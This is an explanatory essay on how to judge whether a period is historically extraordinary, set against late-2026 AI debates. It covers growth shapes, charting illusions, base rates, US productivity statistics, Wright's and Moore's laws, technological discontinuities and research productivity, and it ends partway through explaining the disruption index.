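# How to judge whether a period is historically extraordinary

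## What would make a period historically extraordinary?

A period is historically extraordinary if an unusual amount changes during it or an unusual amount of later history depends on it. People often make this claim about their own time by calling it a turning point, meaning a period after which history departs lastingly from its earlier trend. Historians, economists and philosophers have examined such claims using different evidence, and they often mean different things by them.

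In late 2026 the argument is mostly about artificial intelligence. Jack Clark (2026), a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, announced in a lecture at the International Monetary Fund's October meeting, printed in *Import AI 477*, that "the singularity is here", meaning that AI has begun to drastically speed up science and technology. Will Marshall (2026) wrote in *The AI Debate About Human Sovereignty* that key decisions across global society could soon pass from humans to machines. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, also expect AI to transform society, but at a pace that depends more on people and organisations than on what the systems can do. Rikki Schlott (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Is Scary*, recommended history as a guide to times that feel unprecedented, and concluded from it that technology makes lives better. The historian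 Adam Tooze (2026), in *Chartbook 477 Against historic normalization*, distrusts that use of history because the analogies people choose, such as the nuclear arms race, tend to have reassuring endings.

### Four senses of "extraordinary"

Some of this is disagreement about the facts, and some of it comes from one word doing four jobs. A period can be *fast*, in that much changes per decade. It can be a *break in trend*, in that the rate of change itself shifts. It can be *transformative*, if life after it differs greatly from life before. And it can be *pivotal*, if events in it settle much of the long-run future, whether or not anyone knows it at the time. (Philosophers also speak of *influential* times, when resources spent directly can do unusually much expected good; that takes knowledge as well as opportunity.)

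Clark forecasts a break in trend for science, while Marshall worries about a pivotal moment. Kapoor and colleagues accept that AI is transformative but doubt that the transformation will be fast. Their position is consistent, and *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) had already described electricity and the internet as both transformative and "normal".

Each of these properties has appeared in the past without some of the others. The Black Death was fast, killing a large part of Europe's population within a few years. In England, population swings caused by plague pushed real wages up and down for generations. Yet *When Did Growth Begin?* (Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2025), which estimates English productivity from 1250 to 1870, finds no growth before 1600. In *How big a deal was the Industrial Revolution?*, Luke Muehlhauser judged that world life expectancy soon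 returned to roughly its old level after every such catastrophe. By these two measures, the plague did not change the long-run trend. A historian who credits it with weakening serfdom could still call it pivotal.

The trend in English productivity changed around 1600, but growth was so slow that hardly anyone could have noticed, and economists had to reconstruct the change centuries later. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that productivity grew 2% per decade between 1600 and 1800, or about 15% over a seventy-year life, amid bad harvests, wars and epidemics.

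The Industrial Revolution is the standard example of a transformative period. Muehlhauser gathered long-run estimates from 1000 BCE to 2000 CE. Average life expectancy may have changed by about 5 years before industrialization, but its modern peak was about 36 years above its pre-industrial peak. World output per person stayed between roughly 90 and 200 dollars a year (in 1990 prices) up to 1800, then reached 300 in 1850 and 6,539 in 2000. Muehlhauser found no usable long-run data on happiness or social life and presents the whole exercise as personal guesses, but differences this large would remain even if the estimates were quite inaccurate.

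Going from 200 to 300 dollars in fifty years takes growth of about 0.8% a year, so the figures do not show a sudden change for people living at the time. In the 2021 version of their study, Bouscasse and colleagues describe English real wages as stagnant through the eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries because a fast-growing population held them down. An English labourer could spend a whole working life in the Industrial Revolution and earn no more in real terms by the end of it.

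The founding of a world religion is the best example of a pivotal period that was slow. The sociologist Rodney Stark guessed that there were 1,000 Christians in the year 40 and supposed that their number grew by 40% per decade, which gives about 6 million by the year 300, or a tenth of the Roman Empire. *Book Review: The Rise Of Christianity* explains that this was surprising because earlier authorities had assumed mass conversions, whereas at Stark's rate ten believers need to bring in only four more people every ten years. The empire as a whole barely changed for most of that time. Patheos' *Which Century Changed The Story?* reports estimates that put Christians at 0.36% of the population in 200.

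Stark's starting figure is soft. Bart Ehrman, in *Playing with the Numbers of Christians*, prefers to begin with about 20 followers, as the New Testament indicates, and then needs 56% per decade to arrive at the same place. The general shape has better support. Peter Turchin, in *Easter, Early Christians, and Cliodynamics*, fitted a model in which converts make further converts to a historian's count of Christian names in Egyptian papyri, which Stark had not seen when he made his estimate, and got nearly Stark's curve. Turchin then laid a list of Roman office-holders from 324 to 455 over it, and those points fell close to the line too. (Office-holders under Christian emperors had career reasons to convert, so this second match is a weaker test than it looks.)

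### Growth rates and the shapes of growth

The growth of early Christianity can be described as both slow and fast, because its level and its growth rate are different quantities. The *level* is how large something is at a given moment, and the *growth rate* is the increase as a percentage of that level. On Stark's assumptions, the number of Christians grew by 40% per decade, twenty times the rate at which English productivity grew after 1600. Because the level was much lower at first, the same growth rate added about 3,000 people between the years 100 and 110 and about 1.8 million between 290 and 300.

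*Acceleration* is ambiguous for the same reason. If a workshop makes 100 carts in one year, 110 the next and 121 the year after, its yearly gain rises from 10 carts to 11 while its growth rate stays at 10%. Its output is accelerating in absolute terms but not in percentage terms. Anyone who says that progress is accelerating should say which they mean, since steady percentage growth always produces larger absolute gains each year.

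A growth rate is often easiest to grasp as a *doubling time*, which for modest rates is roughly 70 divided by the percentage. Something that grows 2% a year doubles in about 35 years, and at 7% it doubles in about 10. English productivity, growing at 2% per decade, needed about 350 years to double. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models three possible paths for the economy up to 2030. In the modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to the growth of GDP, the total output of an economy. An increase from 2% to 2.5% would shorten the doubling time from 35 years to 28, and statisticians might need a decade or more to be sure of the change. In the extreme scenario, growth reaches 15% a year, an unmistakable break in trend that would double output in about five years.

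Different shapes of growth can look alike at the start. The three columns below all begin at 10 and rise to 12 in the first step.

| Step | Exponential | Hyperbolic | S-shaped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 14.4 | 15 | 13.8 |
| 3 | 17.3 | 20 | 15.4 |
| 4 | 20.7 | 30 | 16.7 |
| 5 | 24.9 | 60 | 17.7 |
| 6 | 29.9 | infinite | 18.4 |

*Exponential growth* is growth by a constant percentage, here 20% per step, so the doubling time never changes. If *y* is the level, the gain per unit of time is *ry*, where *r* is a fixed rate.

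In *hyperbolic growth*, the gain is proportional to *y*², so a quantity twice as large grows at twice the percentage rate. The column follows the formula 60/(6 − *t*), where *t* is the step. Its growth rates are 20%, 25%, 33%, 50% and 100%, and the formula goes to infinity at step 6. No real quantity becomes infinite, so a hyperbolic trend has to fail before the date when its formula reaches infinity.

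*S-shaped*, or logistic, growth has a ceiling *K*, which is 20 in the table. The gain is *ry*(1 − *y*/*K*). While the level *y* is small, the factor in brackets is close to 1 and the curve is nearly exponential. As *y* nears the ceiling, that factor shrinks towards zero and growth slows. Christianity in the empire had to follow a path like this, because the converted share could not exceed 100%.

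The ratio of each value to the one before shows whether growth is exponential. A constant ratio means that it is. As MathBench's *Do ALL curves get "unbent" by taking the log?* explains, rising ratios mean growth is faster than exponential, and falling ratios mean it is slower. The square numbers 1, 4, 9, 16, 25 and 36 climb steeply on a chart, but their ratios fall from 4 to 1.44, so any exponential growth will eventually overtake them.

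Knowing that a curve must eventually flatten doesn't tell us when it will. Derek de Solla Price's *Little Science, Big Science ... and Beyond* showed that science had grown about 100,000-fold in three centuries and argued that the growth was logistic. If science kept growing at that rate, Price wrote in a passage quoted by Today in Science History, there would be two scientists for every man, woman, child and dog. Growth must therefore slow, but the date is uncertain by decades. A commenter on *All Exponentials Are Eventually S Curves* says people usually make the mistake of placing the present at the midpoint of the S, when it may be at the 1% mark.

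### The bend that is not there

Many charts of progress show a long flat stretch and then a sharp upward bend, with the present at the bend. If the growth is exponential, the bend comes from how the chart is drawn. *Why Every Moment Looks Like a Turning Point in Exponential Growth* (2023) shows this with an invented series from 1900 to 2100, in which each year's value is 1.5 times the last. On a plot of 1900 to 1920, the line looks almost flat until 1910 and then shoots up. A plot of 1920 to 1940 has the same shape, but the surge of the late 1910s has disappeared into the flat part, and the rise now seems to begin around 1935. Plots of periods after 2000 look the same.

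If a quantity grows 50% a year, its value ten years before the end of any window is 1/1.5¹⁰, or 1.7%, of its final value. Five years before the end, it is 13%. These percentages are the same whichever year the window ends. Because the chart's vertical axis is scaled to the largest value, anything more than a few doublings older appears close to zero.

Economic growth behaves the same way over longer spans. Something that grows by a steady 2% a year is at a tenth of its final height 116 years before the chart ends, whatever the end date. The take-off therefore seems to come around 1910 on a long chart that ends in 2026, and around 1810 on one that ends in 1926. Changing the number of years shown also moves the apparent take-off. Plotted over its full two centuries, the invented series looks flat until the 2090s, but over a few years it rises in an almost straight line.

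Real history produces the same impression. Turchin's curve for Christianity rises slowly for two centuries and then seems to explode in the fourth, although Turchin notes that the process generating it had not changed. Price's best-known line, that 80 to 90 percent of all scientists who ever lived are alive now, follows from steady growth and so doesn't show that the present age is unique. According to a Caltech text quoted on the site IntMath, the statement has been true at any time for nearly 300 years. If the number of people entering science doubles every 15 years, and each lives another 45 years, then seven eighths of all scientists who ever lived are alive at any given time, whether in 1750 or 1950.

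A logarithmic scale removes the illusion because equal distances on it represent equal multiples, so steady exponential growth appears as a straight line and a real break in trend as a change of slope. But the scale can also hide changes. *When logarithmic scales hide information* (2020) compares total confirmed COVID-19 cases with new cases per day. The daily figures are noisier, but they depart from a straight line sooner when growth changes. Plotting the rate of change is therefore the best way to look for a break in trend, despite the noise.

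A smooth exponential has no special bend, but it can still reach a level at which something special happens, so smooth growth does not show that the present is ordinary. *Doubling Time* (Neil deGrasse Tyson, 2000) uses the example of algae that keep doubling on a small lake. The algae cover about 3% of the water five doublings before they fill the lake, and half of it one doubling before. Only the last doubling leaves the fish with no open water, though the growth rate never changes. A steep chart is therefore poor evidence of a break in trend, and the shape of the curve cannot show whether a period is pivotal, because that depends on what happens at the levels the curve reaches.

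### Compared with what?

Calling a period extraordinary means comparing it with other cases, which make up the *comparison class*. The *base rate* is how often something is true across that class. It is often a sensible basis for a *prior*, the probability one gives to a claim before considering the evidence. The evidence then raises or lowers that probability.

Muehlhauser's survey covers thirty centuries and finds one transformation on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. Someone who picked one of those centuries at random, knowing nothing else about it, would give it about a 1 in 30 chance of being the one in which that transformation began. If the comparison class included only the centuries since 1700, the chance would be about 1 in 3, even though the century itself is the same. No rule determines which class is right. Neither figure is very reliable anyway, because both are based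 on a single event.

A period's share of human history depends on whether it is measured in people or years. Scientific American reported a 2002 estimate that about 106 billion people had been born since 50,000 BCE, and that 6% of them were then alive. That is about one person in 17, whereas a seventy-year lifetime is about one part in 740 of the years since 50,000 BCE.

The span of time used for comparison matters even more. Suppose output per person has grown by 2% a year for the last fifty years. The present is then ordinary compared with those fifty years but very unusual compared with all of history, since a single year now brings as much growth as a decade did in seventeenth-century England, and before that there was mostly none. This is why *Do we have a technological growth problem?* could call it plausible both that technology is improving faster than ever and that it is not improving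 as fast as it used to. These claims contradict each other only if "ever" and "used to" cover the same years.

Comparing a period with the whole future is harder because nobody can count the cases. If growth follows an S-curve and is now near the middle, later generations will see the present as the steepest part of the curve. If growth rises to 15% a year and stays there for long, they will see the early twenty-first century as slow. Thomas Malthus, who wrote about population and food around 1800, had the same problem. *Fireside Friday, September 19, 2025 (On the Use and Abuse of Malthus)* (2025) observes that farming society seemed to Malthus to have existed forever, as it had to the Romans. That society looks brief and rather quick when set between the hundreds of thousands of years of hunting and gathering before it and the industrial world after it. Malthus could not have known about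 the industrial world to come, and he could have known about the long hunter-gatherer past only if archaeology had developed sooner.

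## Have living standards and productivity grown unusually fast in recent decades?

By the standard statistics, American incomes and productivity grew fastest in the middle decades of the twentieth century and more slowly after 1970. Economists disagree about how to interpret this slowdown, partly because the percentage growth rate can fall even when absolute gains are steady, and partly because the statistics miss much of the benefit people get from new technology.

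### Measuring income and productivity

*Income per head* usually means inflation-adjusted GDP divided by population. Its growth rate is roughly the growth of output per hour, which economists call *labour productivity*, plus the growth of hours worked per person. According to Robert Gordon's *Declining American economic growth despite ongoing innovation* (2018), American output per hour grew 2.82% a year from 1920 to 1970 while hours per person shrank 0.36% a year, so output per person grew 2.46% a year.

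Output per hour can go up simply because each worker has more machinery. *Total factor productivity*, or TFP, is the part of output growth that remains after subtracting the contributions of extra capital and extra labour. The usual calculation starts from

*Y* = *A* *K*ᵅ *L*¹⁻ᵅ

where *Y* is output, *K* is capital, *L* is labour, α is capital's share of total costs and *A* is TFP. In growth rates this becomes

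growth of *A* = growth of *Y* − α × growth of *K* − (1 − α) × growth of *L*

The official American figures for 2025 come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026). In private business outside farming, output grew 2.6%, capital 2.7% and labour 1.1%. If capital's share is three eighths, capital contributes 0.375 × 2.7, or 1.0 point, and labour contributes 0.625 × 1.1, or 0.7. Together they explain 1.7 points of growth, which matches the Bureau's own figure for combined inputs. That leaves 0.9 for TFP. (The Bureau works with unrounded data and published 0.8.)

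TFP is a residual, so it reflects more than inventions. The Bureau lists economies of scale and the movement of resources between firms among its causes, and any error in measuring output or inputs also affects it. The Bureau treats a better-educated workforce as extra labour, so its TFP figure excludes gains from schooling, while other researchers include them.

### Gordon's special century

Gordon (2016) argues in *The end of economic growth*, an extract from his book *The Rise and Fall of American Growth*, that American life changed more between 1870 and 1970 than in any other century. He makes much of his case by describing houses. In 1870, working-class families carried water indoors in pails, warmed it over an open hearth and bathed in a tub in the kitchen, some of them once a month. Light came from candles and kerosene lamps, and thousands of people died in lamp accidents every year,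 according to Knowledge at Wharton's review of the book. By 1940, nearly every urban home had electricity. Gordon also reports that 94% of homes had water and sewer pipes that year, more than 80% had indoor flush toilets, 58% had central heating and 56% had refrigerators.

Houses in recent decades have the same utility connections as before and do most of the same things. Gordon counts the microwave oven as the only kitchen appliance since 1970 to have had much effect. Cars are safer and more convenient but do the same job, and airliners were already flying near the speed of sound in 1958. Televisions, telephones and computers have changed enormously, but Americans spent only about 7% of GDP on electronic entertainment, communications and information technology in 2014. Many of the earlier gains, such as getting running water and moving from farms to cities, could also happen only once.

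The growth figures give a similar picture, with one awkward feature.

| Period (United States) | Output per hour, % a year | Output per person, % a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1870–1920 | 1.8 | about 1.8 |
| 1920–1970 | 2.82 | 2.46 |
| 1970–2006 | 1.75 | 1.75 |
| 2006–2016 | 0.97 | 0.35 |

TFP slowed even more sharply, growing since 1970 at barely a third of its rate between 1920 and 1970. Fast growth began only in the 1920s, halfway through the special century. Gordon explains this delay using the work of the economic historian Paul David, who counted almost four decades between the opening of Thomas Edison's first Manhattan power station in 1882 and the surge in productivity from electrified factories. Engineers first had to perfect the machinery, and electricity had to become cheap. Computers seemed to be following the same path when American productivity growth roughly doubled between 1996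 and 2004, but that surge lasted only eight years. *What Explains the Post-2004 U.S. Productivity Slowdown?* (2017) estimates that productivity growth in the business sector then fell by 1.9 percentage points, from 3.2% a year to 1.3%, and attributes 60 to 65% of the fall to TFP.

The slowdown also appears in data other than Gordon's. The economist William Nordhaus, who reviewed the book in The New York Review of Books, built a second TFP series from other sources. It grew 1.7% a year from 1890 to 1970 and 1.0% a year from 1970 to 2014. Nordhaus did not find the burst of productivity that Gordon sees in the Depression and the Second World War. He attributed the later slowdown to many causes, including energy prices, regulation, the shift towards services and a shortage of great inventions.

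Productivity growth slowed in other rich countries too, from higher starting rates. In Gordon's figures for 1950 to 1970, output per hour grew 4.8% a year in Western Europe. In Japan and the four "tiger" economies of East Asia it grew 6.7% a year, fast enough to double in about ten years. From 2006 to 2016 the rates were 0.6% and 1.5%. The early rates owed a lot to rebuilding after the war and to adopting inventions that Americans already used, so they could not have lasted. Still, the figures support people in Tokyo or Seoul who remember the post-war decades as the time when everything changed.

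In an earlier article, *U.S. Economic Growth Since 1870*, Gordon suggested that slow growth in the late nineteenth century and again after 1972 might both be normal. Economists would then need to explain the sixty years of faster growth in between. On that reading, recent decades are ordinary and look disappointing only because people compare them with that exceptional period.

### Constant percentages or constant amounts

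Calling growth of 1% a slowdown from 2.8% assumes that productivity normally grows by a constant percentage. Thomas Philippon (2022) tested and rejected that assumption in *Additive Growth*. He imagined two forecasters in 1983 who use American TFP since 1947 to predict it up to 2019. One expects exponential growth, while the other expects TFP to rise by a constant amount each year, giving *A* + *bt* after *t* years. Their formulas fit the years up to 1983 about equally well. After that, the exponential forecast climbs far above actual TFP, while the constant-amount forecast stays close to it.

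A forecast from a single starting date could be accurate by chance, so Philippon also made rolling ten-year forecasts for 23 countries with data from 1890 to 2019. The constant-amount model, which he calls additive, did better in every country. The exponential model's errors were 30 to 60% larger on average. In *Is Growth Additive?*, Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) report that a statistical procedure selects the additive model for the United States even when it starts by giving that model a low probability.

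American total factor productivity (TFP), indexed to 1 in 1947, has risen by about 0.0245 every year since. That increment was 2.45% growth at the start, but only 1.2% after forty years, when TFP had nearly doubled, and 1% after sixty. Because the yearly gains did not weaken as the growth rate fell, Philippon finds no TFP slowdown to explain.

Living standards rise faster than TFP in this model because higher productivity makes it worthwhile to invest in more capital per worker. If capital's share of income is 0.3, doubling TFP eventually multiplies output per hour by about 2.7. Output per hour rises by a larger amount each year, even as its growth rate gradually falls towards zero. Around 2010, the yearly gain was worth about $1,560 per full-time worker.

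Under the additive model, a slowdown means that the yearly increments shrink. Measured against the American level of 1947, the euro area's yearly increment fell from 0.037 before 1990 to 0.016 afterwards, and Japan's fell from 0.029 to 0.012. The American increment rose slightly, from 0.023 to 0.027. Judged against constant percentage growth, all three would appear to have slowed.

The yearly increment can also jump. With TFP set at 1 in 1890, Philippon finds that it rose by 0.017 a year until about 1933 and by 0.057 a year after that, and links the change to the large-scale use of electricity and the internal combustion engine. Gordon's mid-century acceleration still appears in this account, but as a move to a larger yearly gain that has lasted some ninety years rather than a wave of inventions that came and went. Philippon guesses that such a jump has a 0.5 to 1% chance of happening in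 any given year, which would mean one every 100 to 200 years on average.

The two models differ on whether discoveries multiply one another. If the boom of the 1930s had come twenty years sooner, American labour productivity today would be about twice as high under exponential growth, because the head start compounds, while GDP would be about 15% higher under additive growth. Philippon finds the doubling implausible, and it is hard to disagree, though intuitions about alternative histories are weaker evidence than the forecasting tests.

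Philippon's increments are steady when gains from education count as part of TFP, but shrink a little over time when those gains are excluded. The twentieth century's expansion of high schools and colleges can't happen again on the same scale, so Philippon accepts that future increments could be smaller.

### What the statistics miss

Gordon and Philippon both rely on measured output, which depends on price indexes. Statisticians calculate real output by dividing spending by a price index, so if they miss a fall in the price of what people actually want, they will understate growth.

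Nordhaus's history of lighting is the best-known demonstration that official price statistics can understate gains in living standards. Those statistics track the prices of lamps, bulbs and fuel, while Nordhaus measured what people pay for a given amount of light, in lumens (a candle gives about 13). For example, lighting a room with 800 lumens for 50,000 hours takes about 50 incandescent bulbs, costing $50, and 3,000 kilowatt-hours of electricity, costing $300 at ten cents each. A single LED bulb provides the same light for $5 plus $30 of electricity, so the total cost has fallen by 90%, from $350 to $35.

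A conventional index records none of that fall, because when the LED bulb enters the index, statisticians link it to the old series as if a dollar spent on it bought only as much light as before. Nordhaus adds that oil lamps, kerosene, incandescent bulbs and compact fluorescents brought similar leaps, and that official figures have therefore understated the growth of lighting "by a huge margin".

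Lighting is a small part of most budgets, though. If a household spends 1% of its income on light, a 90% price cut gives it a one-time gain of about 0.9% of income. For errors of this kind to add a full point to growth every year, the statistics would have to miss a comparable gain somewhere in the household budget every year. That may have happened between 1870 and 1970, when running water, telephones, cars, air conditioning and antibiotics all entered the statistics with much of their value missing.

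GDP also leaves out longer life. If people consumed the same amount every year but lived twenty years longer, the statistics would show no gain. American life expectancy at birth rose from 45 to 72 during Gordon's special century, and Nordhaus reports that studies which put a value on health find that it added more to living standards in those years than before or after. Including health would therefore make growth in that earlier period look even faster.

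People who think growth has been faster than the statistics show usually point to free digital services. Nobody pays for a search or a map, so GDP records little of their value to users, and smartphones have replaced cameras and much else. This could explain the slowdown after 2004 only if the statistics began to understate growth by more than they used to. Gordon thinks this is unlikely because American productivity growth fell by 1.11 percentage points after 1970, rose by 0.88 after 1996 and fell by 1.45 after 2006. To produce that pattern, measurement would have had to get worse, then better, then worse again, even though statisticians' methods changed little.

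Gordon also collects direct estimates of the measurement error. Byrne, Fernald and Reinsdorf (2016) examined computers and communications equipment, where official indexes overstate prices. Correcting this raises measured growth more before 2004 than after, because America later made less of this equipment at home, so the slowdown becomes about 0.3 points a year deeper. Chad Syverson (2017) surveyed attempts to value free internet services. Most of them would explain less than 0.1 point of the yearly shortfall, but one plausible method would explain 0.6, about two-fifths of the 1.45-point fall. Subtracting the 0.3 points from the equipment correction leaves 0.3, or about a fifth of the fall.

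The economic historian Joel Mokyr (2017), in *The Past and the Future of Innovation*, doubts this sort of accounting. Mokyr writes that GDP suited "a wheat-and-steel economy", but services now make up 70 to 80% of value added, and improvements in medicine, retail and public services are very hard to measure. Mokyr also thinks the gap between measured productivity and real progress is growing. The equipment estimates don't settle that, since they don't cover better diagnoses or a better choice of goods. But Mokyr doesn't estimate the size of the gap, so the argument can't show that progress has been fast.

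### Does growth have to slow down?

Mokyr argues that no technological reason remains for growth to slow, although bad institutions could still hold it back. Before the Industrial Revolution, population growth offset most gains in income, while wars and greedy rulers destroyed others. Inventors also rarely understood why their techniques worked, so improvements tended to stall. Mokyr argues that science has removed this last obstacle, and that better farming and smaller families have largely removed the obstacle of population growth.

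This is a good answer to anyone who infers from weak TFP figures that useful ideas are running out. Mokyr also gives reasons to be less pessimistic than Gordon about education. He blames some of the decline in American high schools on policy choices that later governments could reverse, and he expects digital technology to improve teaching.

It is a weaker objection to Gordon's main position, which is that new ideas now raise productivity less than they used to. Gordon denies that everything important has been invented, and notes that American patents rose 28% between 2006 and 2016. Some economists explain the contrast between rising patents and smaller productivity gains by the growing amount of research each advance requires. When Mokyr predicted that technology could change life as much in the foreseeable future as it had since the Civil War, Gordon took "foreseeable" to mean fifty years.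 Productivity had grown about 2% a year for 150 years, so matching the cumulative change in fifty would take 6% a year, more than twice the American rate of 1920 to 1970. But Mokyr may not have been comparing productivity, and that ambiguity is part of the trouble with the debate.

More than half of the fall in American GDP growth after 2006 was unrelated to technology. Gordon attributes 1.04 points of the 1.82-point drop to slower growth in hours worked, as the population aged and fewer people took jobs. Mokyr's argument about knowledge doesn't apply to that part of the drop.

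Mokyr accuses Gordon of inconsistency for worrying both that machines will replace workers and that output per worker will stagnate. Both could happen if displaced workers end up in less productive jobs, and Gordon cites research suggesting that many skilled Americans took such jobs after 2000.

### The years since 2019

Gordon's 2018 figures stop in 2016, near the bottom of the slump. The Bureau's figures for private business outside farming show a recovery since then.

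| Period | TFP, % a year | Labour productivity, % a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1990–2000 | 0.9 | 2.2 |
| 2000–2007 | 1.3 | 2.7 |
| 2007–2019 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| 2019–2025 | 1.0 | 2.2 |

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) reports that output per hour grew 2.3% a year from late 2019 to the third quarter of 2026. Growth has therefore returned to about its average of 2.2% since 1947. The return does not extend to manufacturing, where output per hour grew only 0.3% a year over the same period.

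Forecasts of productivity growth have so far missed in both directions. In *Revisiting U.S. Productivity Growth over the Past Century*, Gordon predicted that business productivity would grow 2.05% a year from 2007 to 2027. Based on official figures, it has grown about 1.8% a year so far. In a later article for an International Monetary Fund magazine, Gordon (2016) expected only 1.2% a year for the whole economy up to 2040. Growth since 2019 has been well above that forecast, even allowing for the fact that productivity usually grows a little more slowly in the whole economy than in business.

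TFP growth in the six years of the recovery was slow compared with 1948 to 1970 but slightly fast by Philippon's additive standard. The Bureau's figure of 1.0% a year is half the 2.0% that Nordhaus reports for American business in that earlier period. By 2020 American TFP was about three times its 1947 level, so Philippon's usual annual increment, 0.027 of the 1947 level, came to 0.9% growth. Philippon counts education as part of TFP, and with education added back to the Bureau's figure, the comparable rate for the recovery is very roughly 1.3%.

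Six years that include a pandemic are too few to establish a new trend, and Philippon thinks even choosing between the two models requires at least ten years of forecasts. Growth in a single quarter is close to useless as evidence because the estimates are revised so much. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reported the first estimate for that quarter, an annual rate of 3.6%, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics raised to 4.9% a month later. Earlier in the year, the Bureau had cut its first-quarter estimate from 0.8% to 0.3% (Quartz, 2026). Even the average growth rate since 2019 rose from 2.0% to 2.2% in a single revision, after new data on hours worked (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2026). The Productivity Institute's *Q1 2026* (2026) warns that the benchmark data may be biased because they leave out unauthorised immigrants. If these immigrants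 are still working, the statistics undercount hours and overstate productivity.

Output statistics can rule out some claims about the present. If American productivity were already growing at 6% a year, averages over several years would show it despite the noise, unless the statistics were missing far more growth than anyone has estimated. The statistics are much worse at detecting the early stages of a large change, because a technology affects national output only once people use it widely. The United States had just 8,000 registered motor vehicles in 1900, too few to affect productivity, and 26.8 million in 1930.

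## What do performance records, patents and lists of discoveries show?

Because new technologies show up late in output statistics, researchers have also tried to measure technical progress closer to its source. They track the performance of machines, the amount of research behind each improvement, the citations and wording of papers and patents, and the dates of famous discoveries. The results conflict, and much of the conflict arises because some studies measure total progress while others measure progress per researcher, per paper or per head of population. The total can hold steady or rise while these ratios fall.

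### Performance curves

In 1965 the engineer Gordon Moore noticed that the number of components on a computer chip had been doubling every year. Ten years later he changed the forecast to a doubling every two years, which is what people usually mean by *Moore's law*. Under this law, progress depends only on time. Over fifty years, the number of transistors doubles 25 times, growing by a factor of about 34 million.

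Theodore Wright, an aircraft engineer, had found a different pattern in 1936. The labour needed to build an aeroplane fell by about 20% each time the total number ever built doubled. *Wright's law* generalises this to

*C* = *C*₁ *x*⁻ᵇ

where *C* is the cost of a unit, *C*₁ is the cost of the first one, *x* is the number built so far and *b* sets how fast the cost falls. A saving of 20% per doubling makes *b* about 0.32. If the first aeroplane costs 100, the second costs 80, the fourth 64 and the eighth 51.

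Wright's law and Moore's law predict the same curve when production grows exponentially. If the number ever built doubles every two years, Wright's law implies that the cost falls 20% every two years, which is a steady exponential decline. Béla Nagy, Doyne Farmer and colleagues tested both laws on 62 technologies in 2013 and found that Wright's forecasts were slightly better but hard to tell apart from Moore's. The predictions differ when production surges, as in a war, because only Wright's law then predicts faster progress.

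Under either law, a technology can improve enormously without any break in trend. The main weakness of these curves is that people tend to draw them for things that got better, and not for things like the speed of airliners, which has hardly increased since 1958.

### Sudden jumps

Sharp breaks in such curves do occur. *Discontinuous progress investigation*, a survey by the research group AI Impacts, examined 38 trends from 21 case studies. It measured each jump by the number of years the earlier trend would have needed to make the same gain. If a record had been rising by 2 units a year and one invention raised it by 300, the jump counted as 150 years of progress.

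The group counted a jump as large if it equalled at least 100 years of progress at the past rate. It found 39 large jumps across 15 of the 38 trends. Patchy records can produce false jumps, so the group also judged whether each one clearly departed from the past trend. Ten events passed that test. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) says each of them advanced some metric more than another century of the old trend would have. The best-known case is the first nuclear weapons, a jump of about 6,000 years according to Discover Magazine.

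Another of the ten is the George Washington Bridge, which nearly doubled the world's longest bridge span in 1931 but did not change the course of history. The most recent of the ten, a new type of superconductor, dates from 1987, so the survey provides no evidence that sudden jumps have become more common in recent decades.

About 32% of the trends in AI Impacts' survey had a large, clear jump. This does not show how common such jumps are in general, because the group deliberately picked cases that looked discontinuous and offered bounties of $50 to $500 for good examples. *A prior for technological discontinuities* judges that 12 of the 50 technologies it examines had a "big" discontinuity. It also tries out the assumption that a third of those would meet AI Impacts' stricter test, which would make the share 8%.

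### Research effort per advance

A technology may keep improving at a steady rate only because more and more research goes into it. In 2020, Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb compared the growth of several technologies with the research devoted to them. *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, Clancy's review of the debate they started, reports that research effort on chips rose nearly twentyfold over half a century while transistor counts kept doubling at the same pace.

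Bloom and colleagues define research productivity as a technology's percentage growth rate divided by the *effective number of researchers*, which is research spending divided by scientists' wages. An industry that spends $20 million when scientists earn $20,000, and $80 million when they earn $80,000, has 1,000 effective researchers both times. For Moore's law, the growth rate stayed the same while the number of researchers rose nearly twentyfold, so research productivity fell to about a twentieth of its old level, halving roughly every decade. Research productivity also fell for crops, whose yields grew at a steady or slowing rate while research effort rose about threefold for some crops and more than twentyfold for others.

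The main objection is to measuring progress in percentages. In Clancy's simplified example, American farm research stayed level from 1980 to 2008, and corn yields rose by 1.5 bushels per acre every year, from about 100 bushels to nearly 150. Bloom and colleagues would call that falling research productivity, because 1.5 bushels was 1.5% growth at the start and 1.0% at the end. Someone who expects progress in constant amounts, as Philippon does for the whole economy, would see no decline.

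That objection works for corn, but if absolute gains are what count, the productivity of chip research has soared, because each doubling adds as many transistors to a chip as all earlier progress did. Few people would accept that conclusion. There may be no natural unit for ideas, in which case "harder to find" has no definite meaning without a chosen metric.

Critics also say the metrics miss some improvements. Henry Kressel points out that engineers have improved chips in many ways besides shrinking transistors, for instance by making them use less energy. Crop yields are also an incomplete measure. OECD's *Is technological progress in US agriculture slowing?* cites an estimate that farmers will pay $5 to $17 more per acre for seed with a genetic trait that makes weeds or insects cheaper to control, even though the trait does little to raise yields directly.

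Alexey Guzey and Eigil Rischel object that progress consists mostly of new kinds of technology. Faster horses may get harder to breed, but people switch to cars. Bloom and colleagues had partly anticipated this objection. They looked at years of life saved, which reflect both antibiotics and gene therapy, and at the sales and market value of firms, which can change technologies. In both cases, the same proportional gain took more and more research. The medical evidence is the better answer to the objection, because a firm's sales can grow for reasons unrelated to research, such as entry into a larger market.

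Each advance now takes more research effort, but this doesn't show that technology has slowed down. As Clancy notes, societies have at least partly made up for lower research productivity by doing much more research.

### The disruption index

Citations offer a way to study science and technology as a whole. The *disruption index* estimates whether a paper or patent displaced earlier work or built on it. The calculation, as Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024) set it out in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, covers everything published in the next few years, usually five, that cites either the paper or something in its reference list. If *F* later works cite the paper but none of its references, *B* cite both, and *R* cite only the references, the index is

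(*F* − *B*) / (*F* + *B* + *R*)

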